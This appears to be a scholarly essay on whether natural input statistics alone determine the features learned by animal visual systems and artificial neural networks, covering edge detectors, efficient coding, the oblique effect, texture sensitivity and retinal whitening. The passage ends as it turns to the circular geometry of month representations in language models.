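# When do input statistics alone give humans and neural networks the same features?

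## Features, data, and what it means for data to fix a feature

Many systems that learn from everyday scenes develop edge detectors, which are neurons, or units in a computer program, that respond to a boundary between light and dark at one angle and in one place. *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) reported early examples. Hubel and Wiesel shone spots and slits of light into the eyes of anaesthetised cats and recorded from single cells in the visual cortex. One cell fired strongly when an upright slit, 1° wide and 8° long, fell on the middle of the region of the retina that affected it. The same slit turned horizontal had no effect, and neither did a round spot large enough to cover the whole region. Hubel and Wiesel attributed this to the region's layout: light on a narrow upright strip excited the cell, light on either side inhibited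 it, and only an upright slit could fall on the strip while missing most of the area on either side.

Monkeys have such cells too, and according to Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, so do humans and mice. Similar detectors appear in artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. When a network learns to sort photographs into categories, the weights of many first-layer units form a small striped patch, known as a Gabor filter, which responds to edges at one angle. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) remarked in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that anyone who trains a network on natural images and doesn't get these filters suspects a bug. Networks trained without category labels learn them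 as well. So does the sparse-coding algorithm that Olshausen and Field (1996) describe in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, which represents each image with only a few of its many units active.

A cat, a sparse-coding algorithm and an image classifier all have edge detectors, despite having different parts and objectives. They also have natural images in common, so the images alone may determine the edge detectors. Testing this requires separating the images' contribution from that of everything else.

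### The parts of a learner

The *input distribution*, p(x), gives the probability that a system receives each possible input x. In outdoor photographs, for instance, a bright region above a dark one is more probable than the reverse, because the sky is above the ground. A *feature* is a property of the input that a system represents, such as an edge at one angle. The system may represent it with a single unit, or with a direction or subspace in the activity of many units. The *receptive field* of a neuron or unit is the input pattern to which it responds. For the cat cell above, this is a bright upright strip with dark flanks. A linear unit computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, so its receptive field is its weights.

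Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep-learning system into four components, and their division serves well here. One is the data. The *architecture* is the form of the computation before any learning; a convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The *objective* (their word is "task") is the quantity that learning improves, such as the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly. The *learning rule* is the recipe for changing the weights. The usual one is gradient descent, which repeats the step

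θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the error and η for the size of the step. Simon and colleagues count the random starting weights as part of the rule, so two runs of one program from different starting weights are, strictly speaking, two learners. *Learner* here means an architecture, an objective and a learning rule taken together.

For an animal, "learning" covers evolution as well as development. In *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) describe neurons as adapting to their signals over evolutionary, developmental and behavioural timescales, and they require anyone who appeals to "the environment" to specify which environment and which timescale. If a kitten had edge detectors when it first opened its eyes, images could still have fixed them, because natural selection could have fitted its ancestors' brains to the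 images those ancestors saw. This limits what rearing experiments can test, since raising an animal in odd surroundings changes the inputs of one lifetime but not the much longer history of inputs to its ancestors.

### The definition and its two tests

For a stated class of learners, and up to stated transformations, a feature is *fixed by the data* if every learner in the class acquires it and it changes when the input distribution changes in the relevant way. Let F(L, p) be the features that learner L has after learning from inputs with distribution p(x). The definition gives two tests.

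1. Hold the data constant and vary the learner. For any two learners L and M in the class, one of the allowed transformations turns F(L, p) into F(M, p).
2. Hold the learner constant and vary the data. When p(x) becomes a q(x) that differs in the relevant way, no allowed transformation turns F(L, p) into F(L, q).

The allowed transformations are the differences we choose to ignore when comparing features. For example, two networks with the same filters in a different order still count as having the same features.

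A feature must pass both tests to count as fixed by the data. Every convolutional network uses the same filters at the top left of an image as at the bottom right. That property passes the first test across all convolutional networks, but it fails the second because it would be there even if they had trained on static, so it comes from the architecture. The exact weights of unit 17 pass the second test because they change with the images, but they fail the first because they also change with the random start.

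An experimenter needs to specify what counts as changing the data "in the relevant way" before the experiment. Otherwise, if a feature stays the same, someone could always say that the data changed in the wrong way. Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, into two halves with no category in common. The first two layers of a network trained on one half transferred almost perfectly to classifying the other. The subjects of the photographs had changed, but presumably the small-scale statistics that early filters depend on had not. *Pairwise statistics* are means and correlations between two pixels at a time, while *higher-order statistics* are the regularities that these miss, such as sharp edges. Olshausen and Field argued that many of the important regularities in natural images are higher-order. Anyone who claims that the data fix edge detectors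 should specify which kind of statistics fixes them.

### How wide can the class be?

No feature passes the first test for every conceivable learner. A network with one unit per pixel, trained to reproduce its input, can reach zero error by having each unit copy one pixel. Every receptive field is then a single dot, and no unit detects edges. Other objectives ignore the images entirely. Gradient descent on the sum of the squared weights shrinks every weight towards zero, whatever the images are. If the objective is a constant, ∇L is zero and the weights stay at their random initial values.

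These learners are impractical, but more realistic ones raise the same problem. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) froze the first layer of several convolutional networks at random filters and trained only the later layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The deeper networks did about as well as when all their layers were trained. So a network can perform well on natural images without learning anything in its first layer, and a method that searched for good weights without gradient descent might well find different first-layer filters.

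We should therefore ask how wide the class can be before some of its members no longer learn the feature. The images are a much more plausible explanation for a feature that recurs across architectures, objectives and learning rules than for one that recurs only across random starts of one program. But allowing too many transformations can make a class look wider than it is. If any reversible mapping counted as harmless, the pixel copier and a complete set of edge filters would have "the same" features, because one can compute either set of responses from the other. We would learn nothing about images from that agreement. A claim of this kind is more informative when it covers a wider class and allows fewer transformations.

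### Other reasons for two systems to agree

Suppose that two systems do share a feature. The data are only one possible reason, and there are at least four others.

Animals can share features because of common ancestry. Cats and monkeys inherited much of their visual system from the same early mammals, so finding edge detectors in both is weaker evidence that data fix the feature than it would be if the detectors had evolved independently. Structures that evolved more than once, as photoreceptors did, are better evidence. Bosch and colleagues point out that the usual neural network architectures also borrow from biology their hierarchy of layers and their map-like layout, in which neighbouring units respond to neighbouring parts of the image. When such a network resembles the visual cortex, some of the resemblance may come from its design rather than its training data.

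Shared labels can also lead networks to learn the same features. Most image classifiers learn categories that people have named, and ImageNet has thirteen separate classes for cats and their wild relatives. Two networks may both distinguish a lynx from a leopard because they were trained on the same labels. Training without labels, or with randomly assigned ones, avoids this problem.

A shared task can lead different systems to the same features, even without labels. Touch, vision and echolocation deliver quite different signals, yet, as Bosch and colleagues note, all three can reveal a solid obstacle, and any animal that moves about has reason to represent one. Simoncelli and Olshausen likewise treat an organism's tasks as an influence on its nervous system, separate from its environment and the limitations of its neurons.

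The last possibility is that the two systems agree only because the measure of similarity is lenient. Researchers often compare a network with a brain by fitting many free parameters that map the activity of one onto the other, and this flexibility can hide real differences. Usefulness is also a lenient measure. First-layer filters transfer from one half of ImageNet to the other, which shows that they are good enough for both halves, but random filters were also good enough on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, Yosinski and colleagues found that transferred weights did better than random ones.

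The definition covers each of these. Ancestry, labels and task are parts of the learner that don't vary if the class of learners is too narrow. Using a lenient measure amounts to allowing too many transformations.

### Three cases

For edge filters in convolutional networks, Chowers and Weiss ran something close to both tests. They asked how strongly a first layer responds to each spatial frequency, that is, to coarse or fine alternations of light and dark. Given K filters w₁, …, w_K and the principal components uᵢ of small image patches (the main directions in which patches vary, each of which corresponds roughly to one spatial frequency), they defined an energy profile

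eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

With the data held constant, the profiles of networks from different random starts correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 between VGG and ResNet, two standard families of architecture, and 0.90 to 0.96 between networks with true labels and networks with random labels. The latter result largely rules out common labels as the cause of the similarity. Stretching every patch in the data by a constant factor along one principal component changed the profile as a formula based on pairwise statistics had predicted.

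Chowers and Weiss found part of the boundary of this class. When they sorted the images by their energy along one component and used the sorted groups as labels, the correlation between networks trained with these labels and networks trained with random labels fell to about zero. The data therefore fix the profile for convolutional networks that learn by gradient descent from labels, such as ordinary object labels, that have almost no correlation with individual patch components.

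The energy profile cannot show whether the data also fix *edge detectors*, because different sets of filters can have the same profile. For example, suppose filter a responds to an edge on the left of a patch and filter b responds to an edge on the right. Replacing them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 leaves the energy profile unchanged, since the cross terms cancel when the squares are added, but each new filter covers both places, so neither is localised. The experiments show that the data determine which frequencies the layer responds to most, but not that its filters must look like edges.

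A face-selective unit is one that responds more to faces than to any other category. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) reports such units in all 36 trained networks examined, which differed in architecture, training images and objective, and in none of 20 untrained ones. But *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reported about 250 face-selective units in the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, under a much looser statistical threshold. If Baek and colleagues are right, the architecture produces the bare preference for faces without any data.

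Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from ImageNet and trained a network on the rest. Two face-selective channels (filters together with their responses across the image) still appeared, compared with four in the ordinary network. They were much less selective, as faces activated them 1.29 times as strongly as the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network. They also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, unlike the ordinary network's channels. So a network can develop a weak preference for faces from pictures of other things, but a strong preference, and one for upright faces, depended on seeing faces.

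The definition of a feature matters just as much when comparing networks with brains. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to 515 photographs one by one, instead of checking only which category produced the strongest response. The face area of one person's brain matched another's with a median correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise. The best network fell short of the human level by 0.32. People and networks therefore share the feature if it only has to respond most to the same category, but not if its responses have to match photograph by photograph. This comparison is not a clean version of the first test, because the people had not grown up on the networks' training images.

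The third case, a preference for texture over shape, concerns how a system uses features more than which features it has. A typical test shows the system a cat's outline filled with elephant skin and records whether it answers "cat" or "elephant". Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to go by the texture and people by the shape, according to the work that *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reviews, and training on images with scrambled textures shifts networks towards shape. The preference therefore responds to the data, as the second test requires. It does badly on the first test, because some changes of architecture, such as filters that take in a larger part of the image, also strengthen the preference for shape. Comparing people with networks cannot show whether the data alone fix the preference, because the learner and the data both differ. Part of the difference may also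 come from the test images. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background of these images, shape scores rose substantially across 86 networks, with no change to the networks.

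## Efficient coding: why common inputs are represented more finely

Systems that all detect edges may still differ in how finely they distinguish one angle from another. People notice a small tilt more easily in a vertical or horizontal line than in a diagonal one, and many other animals show this *oblique effect* too. Vertical and horizontal edges are also the most common in natural scenes. The standard explanation for this match between sensitivity and frequency is *efficient coding*, the hypothesis that sensory systems use limited resources to carry as much information as possible about their usual inputs. The psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed it in the 1950s. Later versions differ in which information they count. Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, count only information relevant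 to behaviour, though they note that researchers studying the eye and other early stages usually assume the information is relevant.

An early success came from the fly. Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, studied neurons in the compound eye that respond to contrast. Such a neuron has a lowest and a highest possible response, and noise blurs the responses in between, so the rest of the brain can tell only a limited number of levels apart. Suppose there are ten. They carry the most information, log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, when all ten occur equally often. Each level should therefore cover a tenth of the contrasts that the fly meets, which means a narrow band where contrasts are common and a wide band where they are rare. A response curve f(s) built in this way climbs one step for every tenth of the probability, so it has the shape of the cumulative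 distribution of contrasts:

f(s) = ∫₋∞ˢ p(u) du.

Laughlin measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes and how strongly the fly's neurons respond to each contrast. The neurons' response curve nearly matched f, the cumulative distribution of the contrasts. The slope of f at any contrast s is p(s), the probability density at s, so the neurons respond most sharply to small changes in the contrasts that the fly sees most often.

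### From the input distribution to sensitivity

The same reasoning extends to whole populations of neurons once we have a measure of sensitivity. The usual one is the *Fisher information* J(s), which describes how well noisy responses distinguish a stimulus value s from its close neighbours. For a neuron with mean response f(s) and Gaussian noise of constant standard deviation n, it is

J(s) = f′(s)² / n².

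When noise is low, the discrimination threshold (the smallest difference that an observer can reliably detect) is proportional to 1/√J(s).

A neuron's limited range of responses limits its total sensitivity. The response of the neuron above always rises with s, so adding up √J over all values of s gives (f_max − f_min)/n, whatever the exact shape of the curve. *Optimal Neural Tuning Curves for Arbitrary Stimulus Distributions* (Wang, Stocker and Lee, 2012) derives a similar limit for a neuron that fires spikes at random times at a rate between h_min and h_max. If spikes are counted for a time T, the total is at most 2√T(√h_max − √h_min). A neuron at its limit can become more sensitive to one value of s only by becoming less sensitive to others.

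The best way to allocate a fixed total ∫ r(s) ds, where r(s) = √J(s), depends on the objective. At the best allocation, a small increase in r must bring the same benefit at every s, because otherwise moving some r from one s to another would improve the objective.

If the objective is to maximise information, then in the low-noise limit the quantity to maximise is ∫ p(s) log r(s) ds, plus a constant. The benefit of a little extra r at s is p(s)/r(s). Setting this equal everywhere gives

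√J(s) ∝ p(s).

If the objective is to minimise the average squared error in estimating s, the quantity to minimise is ∫ p(s)/r(s)² ds. The benefit of a little extra r is now 2p(s)/r(s)³, and setting this equal everywhere gives

√J(s) ∝ p(s)^(1/3).

If one angle is twice as common as another, a system that maximises information has half the discrimination threshold at the more common angle. The threshold there is lower by a factor of only 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 if the system minimises squared error, and by √2 ≈ 1.41 if it minimises average absolute error. Sensitivity rises with p under all three objectives, so the data determine which angle has the lower threshold and the objective affects only the size of the difference.

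The size of the effect also depends on which resource is limited. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2018), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, limit both the number of neurons and the total number of spikes. Maximising information still halves the threshold in the example, but minimising squared error now lowers it by a factor of only 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19. Morais and Pillow (2018), in *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability*, show that the effects of the objective and the resource limit can be impossible to separate. If the fixed quantity is ∫ J^(3/2) ds instead of ∫ √J ds, a system that maximises information also has √J ∝ p^(1/3), so measuring that exponent is not enough to identify the objective.

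This ambiguity limits what we can conclude from the broadest test of the theory. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, compared the information-maximising prediction with published neural recordings from cats or monkeys and discrimination thresholds from people. They tested five properties: the angle, coarseness and speed of visual patterns, and the pitch and modulation rate of sounds. They estimated p(s) from photographs or sound recordings for every property except speed. The theory explained 40 to 69% of the variation in how narrowly neurons were tuned, nearly as much as the best-fitting power of p(s), which had two extra free parameters. It also predicted human thresholds closely, and a rival theory based on minimising discrimination error did much worse. However, the comparison favours one pairing of objective and resource limit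 over another, so it does not establish on its own that brains maximise information.

### The oblique effect in artificial networks

In animals it is hard to vary the images while holding everything else constant. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, did so with networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They began with three: VGG16 and ResNet18, which are convolutional, and a vision transformer, which works largely without convolution. They showed each network striped patches at every angle θ and measured how much the activity y of each layer changed when the angle changed slightly:

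D(θ) = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)².

This is the Fisher information the layer would carry if every unit had independent noise of unit variance. All three networks were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal, as people are, and the effect grew stronger in deeper layers. The same architectures with random initial weights did not show the pattern, and shuffling the weights of a trained network destroyed it. The pattern therefore depends on learning. It appears in quite different architectures, although the three networks also shared the same labels and objective.

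Benjamin and colleagues then rotated every photograph by 45° and retrained some of the networks, leaving out the transformer because it takes so much compute to train. Sensitivity fell at vertical and horizontal and rose on the diagonals, so the images were responsible for much of the pattern. But the retrained networks still had some extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal.

To find the cause, Benjamin and colleagues examined pooling, a step in which a network summarises the responses of neighbouring units. In some networks, such as the older AlexNet, the pooled regions overlap and sample a rectangular grid more densely than necessary. This alone produces considerable sensitivity to vertical and horizontal. The oblique effect in such a network thus has two sources, the photographs and the architecture. Both favour the same angles when the photographs are upright, so only the rotated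 photographs could separate their effects.

Hue allows a cleaner test, because the layout of the pixel grid should not affect it. ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues that were more frequent in ImageNet, and its sensitivity peaked at roughly the same hues as human sensitivity does. When Benjamin and colleagues shifted the hue of every pixel by 90° around the colour circle and trained a new ResNet18, the peaks shifted correspondingly. Hue sensitivity therefore passes the second test, in which the learner stays constant and the data change, for this one architecture. Benjamin and colleagues trained only one network per condition, so we don't know how much the sensitivity curves vary between random initializations.

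### An explanation without scarcity

Efficient coding explains uneven sensitivity as a result of limited resources, but these networks have hardly any such limits. They have no noise when tested, their internal layers have more units than the image has pixels, and deep networks can memorise millions of images of random noise. Benjamin and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in gradient descent, which learns some components of the input faster than others.

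Their simplest model is a linear network that reconstructs small image patches. It multiplies a patch x by a single matrix of weights W, and a perfect solution exists: W can be the identity matrix, which copies every patch exactly and is equally sensitive to everything. Gradient descent approaches this solution unevenly. Let aᵢ be the strength with which W passes on the i-th principal component of the patches, and let λᵢ measure how much the patches vary along that component. If the weights start close to zero and time is in suitable units, then

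daᵢ/dt = λᵢ(1 − aᵢ), which gives aᵢ(t) = 1 − e^(−λᵢt).

The strength aᵢ corresponds to √J in the earlier derivation. For two components with λ = 2 and λ = 1, the network is about twice as sensitive to the first as to the second at the very start of training. At t = 1 the strengths are 0.86 and 0.63, a ratio of 1.37, and by t = 5 the ratio is below 1.01. In this model, the imbalance remains at any finite time but approaches zero as training continues, so its size depends on when training stops.

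In this account, "common" means "variable". A feature present in a fraction p of images has variance p(1 − p), which is close to p when the feature is rare but falls to zero when every image contains it. Gradient descent in the linear model would learn little about a feature that never changes. Efficient coding leads to the same conclusion, because a feature that is always present carries no information.

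Networks that learn from labels behave similarly, but the labels also affect what they learn. How fast a linear network learns a component depends on how much the component varies and how well it predicts the labels, and the network never learns a component unrelated to the labels, however common it is. Frequent features might therefore be better represented because the network sees more labelled examples of them. To rule this out, Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer nonlinear network to sort striped images into 60 bins by angle. They gave the more frequent angles noisier labels, with the noise chosen so that the whole dataset contained equal information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the frequent angles.

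The linear model also reproduces some of human development. During training, the finest stripes it could detect became finer at a steady rate, much as they do in children. Other researchers had attributed the children's improvement to a fall in the brain's internal noise, but the model has no internal noise and improves through experience alone. The mathematics covers only linear networks, and Benjamin and colleagues do not claim that it identifies which features a nonlinear network learns first. They also regard slow learning as an addition to the brain's hard limits, such as noise and energy use.

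If they are right, more kinds of learners would represent common inputs more finely than efficient coding alone would suggest. These would include both systems that make the best use of scarce resources and systems with ample resources that learn by gradient descent for a finite time.

### Sensitivity to textures in people and rats

The angle of a line and the hue of a surface are single quantities. In *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) asked whether natural images also predict human sensitivity to higher-order statistics. They took 724 photographs from the Okavango Delta in Botswana, removed the average pairwise correlations, and made half the pixels in each patch black and half white. They then slid a two-by-two-pixel window over every patch and counted the patterns that appeared in the window.

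Nine numbers summarise these counts. Four describe correlations between two pixels (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals), four describe correlations among three pixels in an L shape, and one describes the correlation among all four. The four-pixel number, for example, is +1 if every window contains an even number of white pixels and 0 if the pixels are random. The horizontal and vertical correlations varied most from patch to patch, followed by the diagonal ones, the four-pixel correlation and the three-pixel ones.

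Hermundstad and colleagues then tested four people on artificial textures in which they could set each number separately. Each display lasted 120 milliseconds and showed either a patterned target on a background of random pixels or a random target on a patterned background. The viewer reported whether the target was at the top, bottom, left or right. Each person completed 47,520 trials. The more a number varied in the photographs, the more sensitive people were to it in the textures.

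To compare the sizes as well, Hermundstad and colleagues treated the two sets of numbers as vectors, scaled them to the same length and took their scalar product, which is 1 for a perfect match. The result was between 0.987 and 0.999, depending on how they had processed the photographs. This measure tends to be high when all the numbers are positive. For example, sensitivities in the ratio 3:2:1 would score 0.93 against three equal ones. Their permutation tests are stronger evidence, because they put the probability of so close a match arising by chance at no more than 0.0003. The photographs also predicted how sensitive people were to combinations of two correlations, with scores of 0.953 to 0.977. The classical oblique effect, at 10 to 20%, is too small to explain the results, since people were about 50% more sensitive to horizontal and vertical pairs than to diagonal ones.

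Sensitivity should increase with variation here because a viewer has to estimate each correlation from a limited patch of texture, which introduces random error. Amplifying a weak signal at this point also amplifies the error, so a system with limited resources should devote them to the correlations that vary most. When the main noise comes after amplification, as at the bottleneck of the optic nerve, efficient coding instead favours less gain for the more variable signals. *Visual processing of informative multipoint correlations arises primarily in V2*, a follow-up that locates this sensitivity mainly in a later visual area than the primary cortex, treats the texture results as evidence that sampling error is the main limit for texture.

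This complicates the rule that the data determine the ordering. If two learners face different kinds of noise, the same images can lead one to favour variable features and the other to suppress them. A positive relation between variation and sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence for efficient coding than it first appears, because the theory could also have explained a negative one. The detailed match across many correlations is stronger evidence. In later work that Tesileanu and colleagues review, the match also held for textures with three shades of grey, across more than 300 directions in a 66-dimensional space.

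Human sensitivity did not match the statistics of natural images in one respect. In natural scenes, the four-pixel correlation extends further in the positive direction than in the negative one, yet people are about equally sensitive to both. Hermundstad and colleagues suspect a limit in neural processing, such as a mechanism that treats the two directions as opposites and so responds equally to each.

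*Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding* (Caramellino, Piasini and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 42 rats. Each of four groups learned to distinguish one kind of texture from random pixels. For one group, the texture differed in overall brightness, as a check that the task worked. For the others, it contained correlations between horizontal pairs of pixels, three pixels or four pixels. The 37 rats that reached the main test were most sensitive to pairs, then to four-pixel correlations, then to three-pixel ones, the same order as in people and in the photographs.

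The rats' sensitivities scored 0.986 against the variation in the photographs and 0.990 against human sensitivities. These scores are weak evidence (p = 0.07 and p = 0.05) because there were only three kinds of correlation to compare. The evidence for the ordering is stronger, since the differences between groups were statistically significant. The ordering also held when the task changed, as rats trained on three-pixel correlations did better when Caramellino and colleagues switched them to four-pixel ones.

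Common ancestry may explain some of the agreement between rats and people. Neither experiment changed the images its subjects grew up with, although Caramellino and colleagues suggest that raising rats in altered surroundings could test the causal claim.

### Adaptation within seconds

Recent experience can change a person's sensitivity much faster than development does. In *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* (Mao, Rothkopf and Stocker, 2025), five people looked at a pattern with a single angle for a minute, and then for five more seconds before every trial. In each trial they judged which of two briefly shown patterns was turned further clockwise. In a control condition, the pattern they viewed before each trial contained all angles equally. Compared with the control, people were better at distinguishing angles close to the one they had viewed and worse at angles a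 little further away. The total of √J stayed about the same, as the derivation above assumes, so adaptation moved sensitivity from some angles to others.

Mao and colleagues argue that this prepares the eye for what it is about to see. They used a head-mounted camera and an eye tracker to record what people saw while walking through a forest. When the angle at one point had been steady for three seconds, the angle in the next video frame was usually close to it, but when it had been changing a lot, the next angle could be almost anything.

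They also tested PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video. After four frames of a pattern at one angle, its first layer was most sensitive at that angle and less sensitive nearby, as people were. None of its units adapts on its own, and its weights stayed fixed, so the change came from activity circulating through the network. The comparison with people is qualitative because they adapted for a minute and the network for four frames.

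People also became slightly better at angles perpendicular to the one they had been looking at, but neither PredNet nor the forest recordings showed this effect. Mao and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from how populations of neurons represent angles. If so, it is a property of the human learner that the images do not explain.

### Precision does not determine the features

All these results concern how finely a system represents a property that the experimenter has chosen. In the derivation, the property was an angle s, and the problem was how to divide sensitivity among its values. Ganguli and Simoncelli likewise start with neurons already tuned to s. Their optimisation adjusts only how densely the neurons are spaced and how strongly they respond, so it could not have produced neurons tuned to something else.

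We also can't tell from a measured sensitivity curve which features the units have. If we replace the activities of two units with their scaled sum and difference, Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)² stays the same at every angle. This is the same mixing that left Chowers and Weiss's energy profile unchanged. A layer can therefore show the oblique effect even if none of its units is a localised edge detector.

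## Pairwise correlations and symmetry: representations that can be computed in advance

For some learners, we can calculate the features from the data before training. In the best-understood cases, the correlation between two pixels or two words depends only on how far apart they are. This symmetry produces wave-shaped features for photographs and a circular arrangement of the months for English text.

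### Correlations in natural images

Nearby points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, and the similarity fades with distance. *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) treats natural scenes as homogeneous, meaning that the correlation between two points depends only on their separation. This is roughly true because a camera can point anywhere, so a tree trunk is about as likely to appear on the left of the picture as on the right. The sky is an exception because it is usually at the top.

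The *power spectrum* R(f), the amount of variation at each spatial frequency f, contains the same information as these correlations. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, measured it in six photographs from England and Greece that showed no buildings or roads. Power fell roughly as 1/f², so a pattern twice as fine had about a quarter of the power.

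Field explained this by viewing distance. When someone walks away from a hillside, its details shrink and move to higher frequencies. If scenes have the same contrast at every distance, each octave (a doubling of frequency) must contain the same total power. An image has two dimensions, so the number of waves in an octave grows as f², and the power of each wave must fall as 1/f². Six photographs are a small sample, and Field expected exceptions, such as images of grass or the night sky.

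### Why the principal components are waves

The principal components of a set of images are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix C. These are the patterns v that C only rescales (Cv = λv), where λ is the variance along v. When the covariance between two pixels depends only on their separation, we can find the components without looking at any images.

Suppose N pixels form a ring, so that none is at an edge, and let c(m) be the covariance of two pixels m steps apart. The matrix then has entries Cⱼₖ = c(j − k). Take a wave that completes f cycles around the ring, vₖ = e^(2πifk/N), and multiply it by C. Writing m for j − k,

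(Cv)ⱼ = Σₖ c(j − k) e^(2πifk/N) = [Σₘ c(m) e^(−2πifm/N)] vⱼ.

The sum in brackets is the same for every pixel j, so C only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector. The sum is the Fourier transform of c and gives the power at frequency f. Waves running in opposite directions have equal power, so we can combine them into a sine and a cosine.

For example, four pixels in a ring might each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between opposite pixels. The components are uniform brightness (1, 1, 1, 1), with variance 2.2; one cycle around the ring, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), with variance 0.8 each; and alternating pixels (1, −1, 1, −1), with variance 0.2. If the correlations were 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the same four patterns would have variances of 1.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5.

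The waves therefore come from the symmetry, and the photographs determine only how much variance each wave has. This affects what counts as changing the data "in the relevant way". Replacing forests with city streets would change the variances but not the waves. To change the waves, an experimenter would have to break the symmetry, for instance by using portraits in which the face is always centered.

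Real image patches have borders, so their principal components are only approximately waves. When Olshausen and Field calculated these components for 8 × 8 pixel patches of natural scenes, they spread across the whole patch, and the vast majority looked nothing like known receptive fields in the visual cortex. The first few appeared to have an angle, but only because they combined a small number of coarse waves. An edge in an image depends on how waves of different frequencies line up, and the power spectrum does not include this higher-order regularity. Finding the principal components of natural images therefore does not, on its own, produce edge detectors.

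### Whitening and its free rotation

Efficient coding suggests another use for pairwise statistics. If one pixel partly predicts the next, sending both at full strength wastes capacity, so a system might remove the correlations first. *Whitening* means choosing filters W so that the outputs y = Wx are uncorrelated and have equal variance:

W C Wᵀ = I,

where I is the identity matrix. One solution, W₀, measures how much of each principal component an image contains and divides by that component's standard deviation. But suppose we then rotate the outputs with any matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I. The new filters QW₀ give

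(QW₀) C (QW₀)ᵀ = QQᵀ = I,

so they whiten the images just as well. For a patch of 64 pixels, a rotation has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 free angles, and the pairwise statistics determine none of them. One rotation gives waves, another gives small spots that have the same shape at every position, and others give filters that resemble edge detectors. Whitening alone cannot explain why a system has one of these sets of filters and not another.

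### The retina's centre-surround fields

Atick and his colleague Redlich selected among these possibilities by adding assumptions about the eye. Their theory concerns ganglion cells, which send the retina's signals down the optic nerve. It assumes that neighbouring cells have the same receptive field, shifted in position, and that each cell takes its input from nearby photoreceptors. Under these assumptions, whitening requires a gain of 1/√R(f) at each frequency. Since R(f) is proportional to 1/f², the gain must rise in proportion to f.

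Such a filter would amplify the finest details most, where natural images have the least power. Random variation in the arrival of photons is about equally strong at every frequency, so at high frequencies the filter would mainly amplify noise. Atick and Redlich therefore argue in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (1992) that the need to suppress noise limits how far the retina can whiten its input. In Atick's version of the calculation, one filter suppresses the noise and a second then whitens what remains. Their combined gain rises with frequency, peaks and then falls. In space, this corresponds to a *centre-surround* receptive field, in which light on a small central spot excites the cell and light around it inhibits it. Many ganglion cells in cats and monkeys have this layout, and others have the reverse.

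The theory also predicts how the filter should change as the light fades. Noise is then a larger part of the signal, so the retina should stop enhancing fine differences and average over a larger area. Recordings from cats and macaques show this change. For people, the theory predicts that contrast sensitivity is independent of brightness for coarse patterns and grows with the square root of brightness for fine ones. Atick used the same constants at every light level and found that the predicted curves agreed well with measurements of human vision.

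Removing correlations between colour signals also leaves a rotation undetermined. The signals from red-sensitive and green-sensitive cones are correlated. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, but so is any rotation of the whitened sum and difference. Atick chose the rotation by requiring that no nerve fibre carry a signal that is mostly noise. In goldfish, the two cones respond best to wavelengths about 90 nanometres apart, so the difference signal is strong enough to have its own fibres. The resulting cells compare red with green in the centre and make the opposite comparison in the surround, as some goldfish cells do. In macaques, the gap is only about 30 nanometres and the difference signal is weak, so the best code mixes it with the sum. This fits the most common ganglion cells in primates, which receive one colour in the centre and the other in the surround. But little was known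 about how correlated the two signals are in natural scenes, so Atick had to assume a value for each animal.

The data therefore fix the centre-surround field only for learners with identical, local, linear filters and a certain kind of noise. There is also some doubt about whether real retinas whiten. Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace and whiten them?*, recorded from 152 salamander ganglion cells during natural movies and found that the cells' firing rates were less correlated than the scenes, but that significant correlations remained. Atick and Redlich's theory allows for some remaining correlation, since it predicts incomplete whitening when there is noise. Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of “whitening” explain the center-surround properties of retinal ganglion...*, challenge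 the whitening explanation itself, arguing that it combines two distinct hypotheses about how the spectrum becomes flat.

### From pixels to words

Many language models represent the twelve months as points on a circle, in calendar order, with December next to January. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain this circle with the same mathematics that explains why the principal components of images are waves.

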